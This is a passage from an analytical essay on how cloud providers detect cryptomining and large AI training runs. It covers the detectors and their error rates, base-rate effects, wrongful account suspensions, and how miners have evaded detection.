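1. A monitoring tool reads 28 event counts ten times a second for 30 seconds. The events include instructions executed, wrongly predicted branches in the program, and cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The result is 300 readings of each event, or 8,400 numbers.
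2. The classifier reduces the 300 readings of each event to 12 statistics, such as the mean, the variance and a measure of how lopsided the readings are. The sample is now a single row of 28 × 12 = 336 numbers, called features.
3. It rescales each feature x to (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature in the training samples. Without this step, very frequent events could drown out rare ones.
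4. It ranks the features by how much they help to separate mining from other work, and keeps the most useful.
5. A random forest produces the verdict. This is a large set of decision trees, each of which puts the sample through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the variance in cache misses is above a certain value. Every tree ends in a vote for "mining" or "not mining", and the majority wins.

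The training procedure derives these tests automatically from labeled examples, which in this case came from two laptops. On each laptop, Gangwal and colleagues recorded the mining of 11 currencies, each with a different algorithm, and 11 other demanding programs, including video encoding, 3D rendering, a molecular simulation, Skype calls and a computer game. They took 50 samples of each, or 1,100 per laptop. They trained the classifier on 90% of the samples, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times.

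The random forest's accuracy was 100% on one laptop and 99.9% on the other. It did about as well with samples of only five seconds, which makes sense if the miner does the same thing in every five-second stretch. In a separate test on mining samples alone, it identified the currency correctly almost 99% of the time.

Another of their tests is better evidence for premise 2. Three programs can mine Bitcoin, and each has its own code around the hash function. Gangwal and colleagues trained the classifier on one of these programs and tested it on another, alongside all the other samples. Accuracy stayed at 99.7% or higher. If the classifier had missed every Bitcoin sample, accuracy would have fallen to about 95%, so it must have recognized nearly all of them. The trace seems to come from the hash function rather than from the code specific to one program.

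### Clean recordings and borrowed laptops

The experimental conditions made classification easier. Gangwal and colleagues restarted the laptop before each sample, left out each program's start-up phase and profiled one program at a time, whereas a rented machine might run a miner alongside a database and a web server. Their monitoring tool also ran inside the operating system, which can count events separately for each program. Some of the 28 counts, such as page faults, came from the operating system rather than the processor's counters. A provider working from the hypervisor would not automatically have the per-program counts or the operating system's counts, and might see only the combined activity of all programs on the virtual machine.

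Eleven innocent programs are also a small sample of what people run on computers. They included no web servers or databases, and none did heavy hashing for an innocent purpose, such as checking backup files for errors, which may be the hardest case to tell apart from mining. The classifier still performed well when it used only the 40% of features ranked least important, which suggests that the task was easy. Mining may affect nearly everything that a processor's counters measure, or these particular programs may just have been very unlike mining. Testing more varied innocent programs would help to settle which.

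A signature recorded on one computer worked on a second computer with the same processor model, but not on one with a different model. Gangwal and colleagues consider this manageable because manufacturers release a limited number of processor models, and the signatures have to be recorded only once for each. This should be easier for cloud providers than for most, because they run many similar servers and know which processor is in each.

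In 2017, a tool called MineGuard had already been designed to detect mining in the cloud. It read hardware counters from beneath the virtual machine, and its developers measured the noise that virtualization adds to the readings so the detector could allow for it. They reported a detection rate of about 99.7% and a performance overhead of less than 0.01%. MineGuard also covered mining on GPUs, which Gangwal and colleagues left for future work.

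Of the mining experiments, MineGuard is the closest precedent, because the provider recognizes the calculation from outside the customer's machine and without reading content. But it dates from 2017. Servers, GPUs and some of the algorithms have changed since then, so its good result does not establish how well the same method would work in a cloud today. Several of the more recent detectors use other kinds of evidence, from inside the machine or from the network.

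### Busy processors and system calls

High utilization alone is a poor sign of mining, because innocent programs can be just as busy and some miners run slowly on purpose. In *CryptoGuard*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a rule from earlier research that flags any program using more than 10% of the processor. The rule caught between 64% and 81% of the miners, depending on the type of malware and the length of observation. A lower threshold would have caught more, but ordinary server programs in the same experiment sometimes used at least as much of the processor as the slowed-down miners.

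Park and colleagues' detector, CryptoGuard, instead monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or send data over the network. A security agent on each machine keeps a compact running tally of the calls, and a neural network uses the tally to estimate whether a miner might be present. A second network examines the machine's individual programs only if the machine looks suspicious. It uses the sequence of calls each program made over the previous 30 to 90 seconds to classify the program as harmless or as belonging to one of two groups of mining malware. The whole process takes about 85 seconds.

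Park and colleagues tested CryptoGuard on 50 virtual machines, running 123 samples of real mining malware from 2021 and five common server programs under heavy load. They report F1 scores, calculated as 2PR/(P + R), which are high only when precision P and recall R are both high. The average score across two types of neural network was 96.12% at the first stage and 92.26% at the second, where the better type scored 96.67%. CryptoGuard could also distinguish mining malware from Mirai, a family of malware that does not mine, so it was not just detecting malware in general.

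These scores probably overstate how well CryptoGuard would handle an unfamiliar miner. Park and colleagues trained the first-stage network on the first 168 seconds of each five-minute recording and tested it on the last 90 seconds, so it had already learned from the same program on the same machine. The malware samples also varied little, since 100 of the 123 belonged to a single family, Sysrv.

CryptoGuard may have learned to recognize the software around the hashing rather than the hashing itself. Hashing needs very little help from the operating system, so most of the system calls must come from that software. XMRig, a popular mining program, frequently makes a call that briefly hands the processor to other programs, which helps keep its processor use low. Sysrv frequently makes a call that changes how a program handles signals from the operating system. Another miner could compute the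 same hashes without making either call so often. System calls are therefore weaker support for premise 2 than hardware counters, which measure the hashing more directly. They do not support premise 1 either, because the agent has to run inside the customer's machine.

CryptoGuard may also use more processor time than the reported 0.06% of the processor per machine, which Park and colleagues measured on an almost idle machine. When they put server programs under load, those programs used an average of 10.97% more processor time with CryptoGuard running than without it, an increase that a provider with thousands of busy machines would notice.

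### Traffic between the miner and its pool

An outside observer can also look for the traffic between a miner and its pool. Most pools use a protocol called Stratum, which has only a few message types. The miner subscribes to the pool and identifies itself, the pool sends it a job, and the miner submits its results. The pool acknowledges the results and sends more jobs. This exchange can continue for days over a single connection.

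Anyone monitoring the network can read these messages if they are unencrypted. Most pools now offer encryption, which hides the text but not the size and timing of the packets, the small units in which data crosses a network. In recordings from *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), more than half of the mining packets were between 105 and 110 bytes long, compared with less than a tenth of packets in ordinary traffic.

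In *Cryptomining Makes Noise*, Caprolu, Raponi and colleagues (2019) were among the first to test how much a classifier can learn from packet size and timing. They ran software for Bitcoin, Monero and a smaller currency, Bytecoin, on a laptop, both directly and through virtual private networks (VPNs), which wrap traffic in another layer of encryption. For comparison, they recorded Skype calls, YouTube videos and office work. Their random forest used the size of each packet, the time since the previous one, and the average and variability of both over five packets.

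When Caprolu and colleagues applied the classifier to incoming traffic, it recognized about 97% of the cryptocurrency traffic. It wrongly flagged 10,255 of the 298,707 events in the ordinary traffic, a false-positive rate of about 3.4%.

This one-in-30 rate applies to individual points in a stream of packets, not to machines, and a single laptop produces thousands of these points. If the errors are spread evenly, nearly every innocent machine will eventually set off alarms, but if they come mainly from one or two programs, most machines may never set off any. Caprolu and colleagues tested only three kinds of ordinary traffic, so their experiment cannot show which is more likely in a cloud with many different customers.

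The study's cryptocurrency traffic also included full nodes, which are computers that keep a complete copy of a currency's ledger and may not mine at all. Full nodes send and receive far more data than miners in a pool, which produce very little traffic. The median gap between packets arriving at the Monero miner was 14 seconds, so the classifier would need more than a minute to collect the five packets it uses for its averages.

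CryptoCatch, the more recent system by Shi and colleagues, analyzes encrypted traffic in groups of ten packets. It calculates statistics from the packets' sizes and timing and passes these to a series of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. In the laboratory, the classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.99 and a recall of 99%.

Shi and colleagues' laboratory data contained roughly equal amounts of mining and ordinary traffic, though mining is rare on a real network. They also recorded most of the mining traffic themselves but took the ordinary traffic from a public dataset of 25 users, published in 2017. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to tell the two networks apart, rather than to tell mining from other activity.

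They then tested the classifier on six hours of traffic from a campus network, which contained 150 mining streams among 28,074 encrypted streams. Even on its more sensitive setting, it found only 132 of the 150, a recall of 88%.

### Checking with the pool

A network classifier can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, because an investigator can check the connections it flags. When CryptoCatch flags a connection, it sends the server at the other end the opening message that a new miner would send. A pool normally responds with a job, an acknowledgment or an error message, all of which contain the standard fields of the Stratum protocol. Other servers are unlikely to respond in this format. The check takes a fraction of a second and requires no access to the customer's machine.

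Shi and colleagues tested this probe on 149 addresses of known pools. These included large public pools, private pools that the researchers had set up, and proxies, which pass messages between miners and a pool. All responded except two services for mining in web browsers, which appear to ignore anyone without a registered key.

On the campus network, the classifier at the sensitive setting flagged 3.85% of the innocent streams, or about 1,075 false alarms, along with 132 real cases. The probe eliminated all the false alarms and kept all 132 real cases.

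Shi and colleagues describe the benefit differently, as a reduction in false positives from an industry average of around 30% to below 5%. They cite no source for the 30%, and it does not come from their experiments. In their test on six hours of traffic from one campus, the probe reduced their classifier's false positive rate from 3.85%, which was already below 5%, to zero.

Network detection can be much less precise without a way to confirm suspicions. The best classifier in Deelen's thesis, *Detection of cryptominers in the wild*, had a recall of 98.11% but a precision of only 19.55%, so about four in five of its flags were wrong. An analyst checking each one by hand would spend most of the time on innocent traffic.

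In the longest trial of automatic confirmation, *MineShark*, Xi, Fu and colleagues (2025) monitored a university's internet connection for ten months. Their classifier detects repeating sequences of messages, which stay much the same when a miner changes pools or turns on encryption. A second stage compares the suspicious connections with one another, discards the obvious false alarms and probes the most likely pools. This stage automatically removed more than 99.3% of the false alarms. The system found connections to 105 pools before the university's commercial security products blocked them, and 17.6% of these connections were encrypted.

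This is stronger evidence than a laboratory score, because the traffic was real and mining made up only a small part of it. Xi and colleagues criticize earlier studies for relying on balanced datasets in which the researchers already know which traffic is mining. But without such labels, they could not measure recall, the share of miners their system caught. The system can also confirm a pool by inspecting the contents of messages instead of probing, so its results cannot be credited entirely to methods that don't read content.

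The probe works because a public pool earns money from the miners who join it, so its server has to respond to strangers. The computers in a training run all work for the same customer and have no comparable reason to respond to an outsider, so a provider could not use a probe to confirm that a customer was training a model. The success of CryptoCatch and MineShark is therefore good evidence that providers can recognize pool mining, but it has little bearing on AI training. The experiments with hardware counters are more relevant, but they have no check like the probe to catch their mistakes.

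Even for mining, the probe can establish that a server is a pool, but not that the customer is mining without permission. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot tell a researcher who studies mining from someone who does it for profit. The operator of a private pool can also block the probe by refusing connections from strangers. If a customer mines alone, there is no pool to probe, and a provider would have to rely on evidence from the machine itself.

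## Error rates in the laboratory and across a whole cloud

Premise 3 is that errors are rare enough for providers to act on what they find. In the laboratory, the better mining classifiers were wrong about at most a few samples in a hundred. But a cloud provider screens far more machines that aren't mining than any laboratory does, so even a classifier that is right about nearly every machine can be wrong about most of those it flags.

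### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a provider screens N machines. Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false-positive rate f. The detector correctly flags N × b × r miners and wrongly flags N × (1 − b) × f innocent machines. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels N:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Suppose a cloud has 1,000,000 machines, of which 1,000 are mining, and a detector has 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector would flag 990 of the mining machines, along with 9,990 of the 999,000 others. Its precision would be 990/10,980, or 9%, so an analyst who checked every flag would find about ten machines that are not mining for each one that is.

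Better recall would hardly improve precision, which would be about 9% even if the detector caught all 1,000 miners. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms and raise precision to about 91%. As a rule of thumb, when recall is high, most flags are correct only if the false-positive rate is lower than the base rate, which is 0.1% in this cloud.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear understanding of what counts as a low false-alarm rate. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers expected, and they traced the excess to the base rate.

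A false-positive rate of 0.01% is also hard to demonstrate. If a detector makes no mistakes on n independent innocent samples, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Demonstrating 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 innocent samples without an error. The campus test by Shi and colleagues came close, with no false alarms among about 28,000 innocent streams after the probe, but it counted streams rather than machines or customers. Most laboratory tests use far fewer samples.

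### Screening by size first

The base rate is more favorable for detecting AI training than for detecting mining, because regulators care mainly about very large runs and a provider can ignore every customer who rents too few chips for one. Suppose that leaves 200 customers, of whom 20 are training. With the 98.9% recall and 3.06% false-positive rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured for their classifier, the provider would flag on average 19.8 of the 20 and 5.5 of the other 180, for a precision of about 78%.

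If the provider applied the same classifier to a million customers, including the same 20, it would get about 30,600 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. Screening by size raises the base rate from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 10 without changing the classifier. Billing records already show how many chips each customer rents, and a customer with only a handful cannot complete a very large run in a reasonable time. The screen removes most innocent customers and misses few real cases, apart from developers who split a run across several accounts or providers. The classifier then produces about 25 flags, few enough for someone to investigate each one.

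A provider trying to detect mining has to watch small accounts as well as large ones, because any amount of mining breaks the rules.

The 78% depends on invented numbers, however. If only 2 of the 200 customers were training, precision would drop to about 25%. Many of the customers who remain after screening probably also run AI models at scale, and inference is harder to distinguish from training than most other work is. Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate is an average over inference, rendering, mining, scientific computing and idle GPUs, so the rate among large AI customers could be higher. Their precision was 97.39%, but 867 of their 1,404 runs were training, a far higher share than a provider is likely to see.

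### From 30 seconds to 90 days

The example also treats the two rates as if they applied to customers. Rahman and Tajdari measured them on 30-second windows of GPU readings, and a 90-day run contains 259,200 such windows. The provider needs the rate at which it would wrongly flag customers over the whole period, which depends on how it combines the windows and whether the errors are independent.

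If a classifier's errors on different windows were independent, combining many windows would make even a mediocre classifier nearly perfect. A provider that acted on any single flagged window would have an even chance of accusing an innocent customer within 12 minutes and collect about 7,900 false flags on that customer in 90 days. A provider that waited for many windows and acted only if more than half looked like training would almost never be wrong, because about 3% of an innocent customer's windows would be flagged, compared with about 99% of a training run's.

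Real errors tend to repeat because customers tend to repeat their work. In the extreme case, the classifier always mistakes the work of 3.06% of innocent customers for training and never misclassifies the work of the rest. The false-positive rate would then be the same after 90 days of monitoring as after 30 seconds.

Some evidence suggests that errors do repeat. Rahman and Tajdari found that accuracy stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% for windows of 15 to 120 seconds. If the errors were mostly random noise, eight times as much data should have removed more of them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by one GPU and tested several detectors on the recordings. One classifier from earlier research gave the label "training" to every window of prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt, so recording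 for longer would only have added more errors.

Kimpson also tested a rule that raised an alarm only if the classifier flagged three out of five consecutive windows. The classifier wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of windows in ordinary inference. If those errors had been independent, the rule would have produced no more than about one false alarm every eight hours. It produced three in less than half an hour of inference, partly because successive windows overlapped. It produced none in more than eight hours of idling, so the rate depended heavily on what the GPU was doing. Half an hour is too short to measure the rate well, but if that rate held, a single GPU would set off about 13,600 false alarms in 90 days.

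A more careful rule weighs how suspicious each window is. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested one on simulated measurements of a data center's power draw, divided into five-minute windows:

1. The detector gives each window a score for how much it looks like training. The rule compares this with the scores of 5,000 windows that contain no large training run, and finds the share p that score at least as high.
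2. It converts p into a factor, 1/(2√p). A window that looks more like training than 99% of the comparison windows has a p of about 0.01 and a factor of about 5. The least suspicious window possible has a p of 1 and a factor of 0.5.
3. It multiplies the factors together as the day goes on and raises an alarm if the product passes 1,000.

For an innocent data center, the factor averages about 1, so the product does not tend to grow. If the windows are independent, the chance that the product ever passes 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the monitoring lasts. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the rule raised three false alarms. Raising an alarm whenever a single window looked more suspicious than 99% of innocent ones would have produced at least one false alarm on about 94% of days, if the errors were independent.

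The rule is still vulnerable to repeated errors. If an innocent customer's work always looks more like training than 90% of the comparison windows, each window has a p of 0.1 and a factor of about 1.58. The product then passes 1,000 after 16 windows, or 80 minutes. Kimpson and colleagues warn that false alarms at a real facility could be correlated for weeks. They also list innocent work that may have a rhythm like training, such as evaluating a model in bulk or processing prompts on servers that do nothing else. A provider could calibrate the rule on its own records, but it would first need to know which customers had not been training.

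Mining detectors that search for known code have the same problem, because an innocent program that matches a pattern will match it at every scan. Google Cloud's daily limit on alerts spares the customer up to 47 repeats from its half-hourly scans, but does not make the alert more likely to be correct.

### What providers disclose about their errors

No major provider appears to have published a false-positive rate for its mining detection, though technology companies sometimes publish such figures for other defenses. *When protections outlive their purpose* reports that outdated protections at GitHub wrongly blocked three or four of every 100,000 web requests, a rate GitHub considered unacceptable.

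Google comes closest to publishing a false alarm rate. Google Cloud's *Policy violations FAQ* says that its algorithms may flag a customer's intentional behavior as malicious "in extremely rare instances". The statement covers every kind of violation, not only mining, and Google does not explain whether the instances are rare as a share of customers, flags or something else. A hundred false alarms among a million customers would be extremely rare, but if the algorithms also found only 100 real cases, half of the flags would be wrong.

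DigitalOcean, a smaller provider, once told a locked-out customer that it had not seen enough other workloads that look like mining to justify questioning customers before shutting them down. It may have seen more than it realized, because a provider learns about its false alarms mainly from customers who complain, and some will leave without complaining.

Google also offers a kind of guarantee, but for the opposite error. Under Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program*, customers can claim credits for the cost of mining that Google failed to detect, up to $1 million in any 12 months. They must have the Premium or Enterprise version of Security Command Center, claim within 30 days of the start of the attack, and follow Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices*, which include turning on two detection services for every project and monitoring a security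 mailbox continuously.

The program covers only unauthorized mining on Linux virtual machines rented through Google's Compute Engine. It excludes Windows machines, Confidential VMs, Google's Kubernetes service, several other products, and any mining by the customers themselves.

Google would be unlikely to make this offer if it expected to miss many attacks, but the terms are weak evidence of its actual recall. Customers cannot claim for an attack that goes unnoticed for more than 30 days, which is the worst kind of miss. Google's liability also ends with its first warning, even if that warning doesn't mention mining and only reports that someone has leaked a login or made a change through the anonymity network Tor. Nor is the program evidence of a low false-positive rate. If anything, it gives Google a reason to send more alerts, because each one limits what Google might owe.

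The default setting of Google's memory scanner is another indirect clue to its error rate. In *Google Cloud adds new cryptomining threat detection capability*, Cimpanu reported in 2022 that Google had left the scanner off by default to avoid false positives. In Google's announcement, Peacock presented the opt-in as a way to preserve customers' trust and did not mention false positives. Google later began scanning Premium customers by default, which suggests that false alarms have not been a serious nuisance. This evidence is weak because the alerts do not stop any machines and customers do the work of checking them.

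### Customers locked out by mistake

A few wrongful suspensions have become public, usually because the customer complained loudly or had many users of its own. These cases show how mistakes happen but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

In May 2019, Raisup, a two-person AI startup, quickly started ten machines at DigitalOcean and ran them at nearly full load. It was running a script to make its data easier to process, according to The Register's *'We lost everything, our servers, and one year of database backups'* (2019). DigitalOcean later explained that its mining detector uses processor load and the way customers create machines, along with account records such as payment history. Raisup was running on credit and had no clear payment history, so the usual safeguard failed, and the system locked the account and shut down the machines.

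An employee unlocked the account 12 hours later but forgot to mark it as approved for heavy processor use. Three hours after that, the system locked it again. A second employee took 29 hours to review the case and then refused access permanently. DigitalOcean restored the account a few hours later, after Raisup's complaints on Twitter drew attention. Raisup was locked out for nearly 46 of 49 hours.

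The second lock repeated the first error, since the same work set off the same detector. The human review also failed. DigitalOcean notes that most customers who appeal are bad actors, so a reviewer may come to expect guilt and miss the occasional innocent customer. The company said it was considering a second reviewer for every final refusal, and a manual check before shutting down anyone who had been a customer for more than 90 days.

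The case complicates the comparison with AI. Many AI startups are young companies that live on credit and suddenly need a lot of computing, a pattern that can trigger a mining detector.

Testing in advance does not always reveal these errors. In February 2026 Railway, a company that hosts software for other developers, introduced new rules against an unspecified kind of abuse. Over (2026) writes in *Incident Report* that the rules had passed extensive tests and a dry run on the live platform. Railway began enforcing them two hours after the dry run, and they shut down legitimate applications and databases. The mistake affected about 3% of workloads, close to the false-positive rate in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, but across a whole platform this amounted to a major outage.

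In May 2026, Google suspended Railway's account in an automated action that affected many customers. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, call the suspension incorrect and say Google did not contact individual customers beforehand. TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) links the action to a surge in abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and reports that Google had warned the affected users. It names no source for either claim.

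If mining was the reason for the suspension, the detector may have been right. Railway runs other people's programs, so Google could have correctly detected a miner among Railway's users and then suspended the whole platform. Nobody has confirmed that this happened, but a classifier's error rate does not measure this kind of mistake. An AI company that rents chips and lets its own customers use them could run into the same problem.

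### Alerts, suspensions and reports

Providers send alerts and suspend accounts, so they evidently consider their detections accurate enough to act on. They may make few mistakes, or their mistakes may mostly harm other people.

The precision a provider needs depends on what it does with a flag. If acting on a real case brings benefit B and acting on an innocent one does harm C, acting is worthwhile on average when precision is higher than C/(B + C). The benefit therefore has to be more than about ten times the harm at a precision of 9%, but only a little more than a quarter of the harm at 78%.

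A mistaken alert does little harm, since the customer just checks the machine and finds nothing wrong. A correct alert can prevent a very large bill. Even a precision of 9% may therefore be acceptable for cryptojacking, provided that customers don't receive so many alerts that they stop reading them.

A mistaken suspension does much more harm, which can continue after the suspension is lifted. Google restored Railway's access to its account within minutes, but the disks, machines and network took hours to recover, and the outage lasted about eight hours. The provider can also lose business. Railway spends an eight-figure sum with Google each year, according to TechRadar, and InfoQ (2026) reports that Railway decided to keep Google Cloud only as a backup. Google normally warns customers first and allows them to appeal, but it may suspend them without notice in an emergency. It answers most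 appeals within two business days, which is a long time for a company whose product is offline.

A mistaken report to a government is harder to undo than a mistaken suspension, because the provider can restore an account but cannot take back what it has disclosed about a customer's business. A suspended customer also notices at once and can complain, which is how the public learned about Raisup and Railway, whereas a customer reported in secret may never find out. At the 5% error rate that concerns Heim and colleagues, a provider would mistakenly report nine of 180 innocent customers.

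One classifier can serve all these purposes with different thresholds. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for hidden training to tolerate more false alarms than a provider that wants to keep its customers. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but does not establish a violation. In the example with 200 large customers, a provider could ask each of the 25 or so it flagged for an explanation before reporting anyone, although this would also warn a developer that was hiding training. In the cloud of a million machines, the provider would have to check nearly 11,000 flags.

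## How miners avoided detection and what it cost them

Premise 4 is that evasion costs miners enough that detection still works. Miners have avoided detection mainly by running below full speed, hiding the mining pool they report to, spreading the work over many free accounts, or mining inside a legitimate customer's account. The cost of each method depends heavily on who pays for the machine.

Nearly all the evidence comes from providers and security companies describing miners they found. It probably makes miners look more careless than they are, because it leaves out those who stayed hidden. Many of these companies also sell protection against mining, so they have a reason to emphasize the losses.

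### Running below full speed

When a miner uses only part of the processor, high utilization becomes a less reliable warning, and the victim has less reason to investigate because their own programs keep working. In *A Floating Battleground*, Fuentes, Hilt and colleagues ran the mining program XMRig on one of their own cloud servers, which also hosted a web service. Utilization rose from an average of 13% to 100%, and the web service became slow or even unusable. They estimated that the server's cost would rise from about $20 a month to $130.

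Some miners therefore limit how much of the processor they use. Trend Micro's *Unpacking Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency Miners That Abuse GitHub Actions and Azure Virtual Machines* describes one from 2022 that used at most 70%, apparently to avoid raising suspicion or overloading the server. TeamTNT, a group that mined on hijacked cloud servers, also capped its miners' processor use, according to Fuentes and colleagues.

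Defenders can respond by comparing a machine's current load with its usual load. Fuentes and colleagues advise customers to learn how busy each application normally is and to set alerts for anything above that level. A miner capped at 70% would still stand out on a server that usually runs at 13%, though not on one that renders video all day.

### What a thief loses by slowing down

Researchers who study mining detectors tend to assume that attackers will not give up speed to avoid detection, because they are paid for speed. Gangwal and colleagues, for example, expected evasion to cut into profit. This argument is good for miners who pay for their machines but much weaker for those who steal computing time.

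Suppose a machine mines coins worth v an hour at full speed and costs c an hour to rent. A miner runs it at a fraction s of full speed and lasts T hours before someone stops the mining. The miner's profit is then:

- for a paying customer, (s × v − c) × T
- for a thief, s × v × T

Suppose mining at full speed earns $1 an hour (v) and the machine costs 80 cents an hour (c). A paying customer makes 20 cents an hour at full speed and loses 30 cents an hour at half speed. A thief doesn't pay for the machine, so slowing to half speed cuts the thief's income from $1 to 50 cents an hour, and mining remains profitable at any speed above zero.

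In practice, mining in the cloud is far less profitable than in this example. *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022) attributes more than $8,100 in mined cryptocurrency to TeamTNT, at a cost to its victims of more than $430,000, or about $53 for every dollar the group earned. At half speed over the same hours, TeamTNT would have earned about $4,050 and still paid nothing for the machines. A customer paying the whole bill would have lost about $422,000 at full speed and $426,000 at half speed, so the price of the machines would deter that customer far more than the cost of hiding.

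Thieves have some expenses, such as buying stolen logins and running the servers that control their miners, and a very slow miner might not earn enough to cover them. But slowing down never causes a loss on the computing itself, because the thieves don't pay for it.

Slowing a miner down to avoid detection is worthwhile only if it then runs long enough to make up for the lost speed. A miner at 70% of full speed has to run about 43% longer to earn the same amount, and one at half speed has to run twice as long. If the victim would notice a miner at full speed after one day but a miner at half speed after a week, the slower one earns three and a half times as much.

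Often, though, mining ends for reasons unrelated to utilization. Fuentes and colleagues found that mining groups' biggest obstacle was one another. Many groups' programs look for rival miners on a hijacked server and delete them, and a miner that expects to be deleted soon has little reason to limit its utilization. In one case, the group 8220 broke into a server held by a rival, Kinsing, seven times within a few days and never stayed for more than 13 minutes.

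This rivalry also led Kinsing to change its software so that competitors could no longer find it automatically, which made it harder for defenders to find as well. Otherwise, the groups seldom had to change their methods, because few cloud servers ran any security software. The group Outlaw, for example, worked in much the same way in 2020 as it had in 2019. Fuentes and colleagues studied these groups mostly in 2021, and defenses have improved since then. Even so, when miners don't try to evade detection, the reason may just be that nobody is monitoring for them.

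### Hiding the pool

Alerts based on network records depend on recognizing a pool's address. A miner can weaken them by sending its results through an intermediate server, so the provider's records show only an unfamiliar address. Cyware reports that PURPLEURCHIN, an operation discovered in 2022, ran its own relay. The relay made the operation's connections to pools harder for network scanners to find and obscured the wallet address that received the coins. Fuentes and colleagues note that some groups use private pools.

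Hiding the pool behind a relay server hardly slows mining. The main expense is setting up and maintaining the relay, and this grows little as the miner adds machines, so the method burdens small operations more than large ones. But all the hijacked machines may contact the same relay, so a provider that identifies one machine could search its records for the others.

Providers and researchers have responded with methods that don't need a list of known pools. GuardDuty, for example, alerts on unfamiliar DNS resolvers, and the probe that Shi and colleagues designed received responses from proxies as well as pools.

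Many miners haven't hidden which pools they use. Microsoft lists the ten mining domains that intruders used most in hijacked Azure accounts, including large public services such as NiceHash and F2Pool. The company considers a connection to any mining pool a strong sign of compromise. The intruders may have been careless, or they may have expected their victims not to read alerts.

### Spreading over many free accounts

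Many companies give away small amounts of computing to attract customers. A miner who opens enough free accounts can accumulate a substantial amount, a practice called freejacking. No single account runs up a large bill or asks for a higher quota, so signals based on size become much weaker.

*The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) describes how PURPLEURCHIN did this on services including GitHub, Heroku and Buddy. Developers use these services to build, test and run software, so short bursts of heavy computing are normal there. The operation automated much of its work and regularly replaced its accounts. TechRadar's *Free cloud dev accounts are being abused for crypto mining* reports that the security company Sysdig found more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at Heroku and 900 at Buddy.

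Each account was worth little. GitHub offered 2,000 free minutes a month, or about 33 hours, according to Computing's *Novel PURPLEURCHIN attack uses multiple clouds for cryptojacking*. Sysdig estimated that a free account cost GitHub $15 a month and Heroku or Buddy $7 to $10. At those rates, the accounts Sysdig found would have cost the three companies a combined $21,000 to $29,000 a month, approximately.

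The miner earned only a tiny fraction of this. Sysdig estimated that mining one unit of the currency Monero, then worth about $150, on free accounts would cost the provider more than $100,000. HKCERT's *Massive cryptomining campaign abuses free tier cloud dev resources* puts the damage from ordinary cryptojacking at roughly $11,000 per Monero. The $100,000 figure is hypothetical, because PURPLEURCHIN was mining less valuable currencies, and Sysdig's analysts suspected that the operation was not yet directly profitable. Still, the comparison shows how much waste a miner can tolerate when someone else pays for the computing.

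Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later traced more than 130,000 accounts to Automated Libra, its name for the group behind PURPLEURCHIN. The group used more than 40 cryptocurrency wallets and automated its coin trading. At its peak in November 2022, it opened three to five GitHub accounts every minute, according to The CyberWire's *An analysis of the PurpleUrchin campaign*. The group also opened paid accounts with false or stolen cards and left the bills unpaid.

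Infosecurity Magazine's *Freejacking Campaign By PurpleUrchin Bypasses Captchas* reports that Automated Libra began using processors more aggressively. This makes sense for an account with a fixed allowance of free minutes. The minutes run out on schedule at any mining speed, so mining slowly would only waste them.

Providers responded by making accounts harder to open. They added CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to stop automated sign-ups, and asked even free customers for card details. The group found ways around both. According to TechTarget, Michael Clark of Sysdig warned that providers might eventually charge more or end their free tiers. Legitimate users would then bear part of the cost of the response.

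Companies also shut down the miners they found. Trend Micro identified more than a thousand GitHub repositories, or project folders, that contained code for mining on GitHub's free machines. It reported them to GitHub, which disabled many of the miners. Some of these miners were easy to catch. One had saved copies of the same instructions in several places, apparently without knowing where GitHub would look for them. Using many accounts hides the size of an operation, but Trend Micro was able to link several accounts because they sent their coins to the same wallet.

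### Working inside a hijacked account

Providers have good reason to suspect a new account with no payment history. An intruder who takes over an established customer's account avoids this suspicion and may also gain a large quota. In a 2023 investigation, Microsoft recorded losses of more than $300,000 and described such mining as "more challenging to identify" than free-trial abuse.

Some intruders moved a victim's subscription, the unit through which Azure manages and bills for machines, to another organization's control. This hid some of their activity from the victim's administrators and left investigators with incomplete records. Others obtained higher quotas, in some cases a month before using them. Requesting more capacity was a risk because Microsoft reviews those requests.

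The initial break-in seems to have taken little effort. Nearly all the compromised accounts lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Microsoft suspects that most of the passwords came from leaks, and found no sign that the intruders had guessed them.

The intruders found it harder to hide when starting machines, because they had to start many quickly to profit before the customer noticed. In one case they did this in three hours, in a sequence so regular that Microsoft could attribute it to a particular attacker. Some intruders staggered their requests, but Microsoft says automated attacks almost always produce an unusual pattern. The assumption about speed is more accurate here, because thieves can run each machine slowly at no expense but lose a lot if they take weeks to acquire the machines.

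Microsoft advises customers to require multifactor authentication, limit unused quota and watch for unexpected quota increases. It also sells alerts for the sudden creation of many GPU machines. These measures make it harder to exploit a stolen login, but do little about a customer who mines on their own account.

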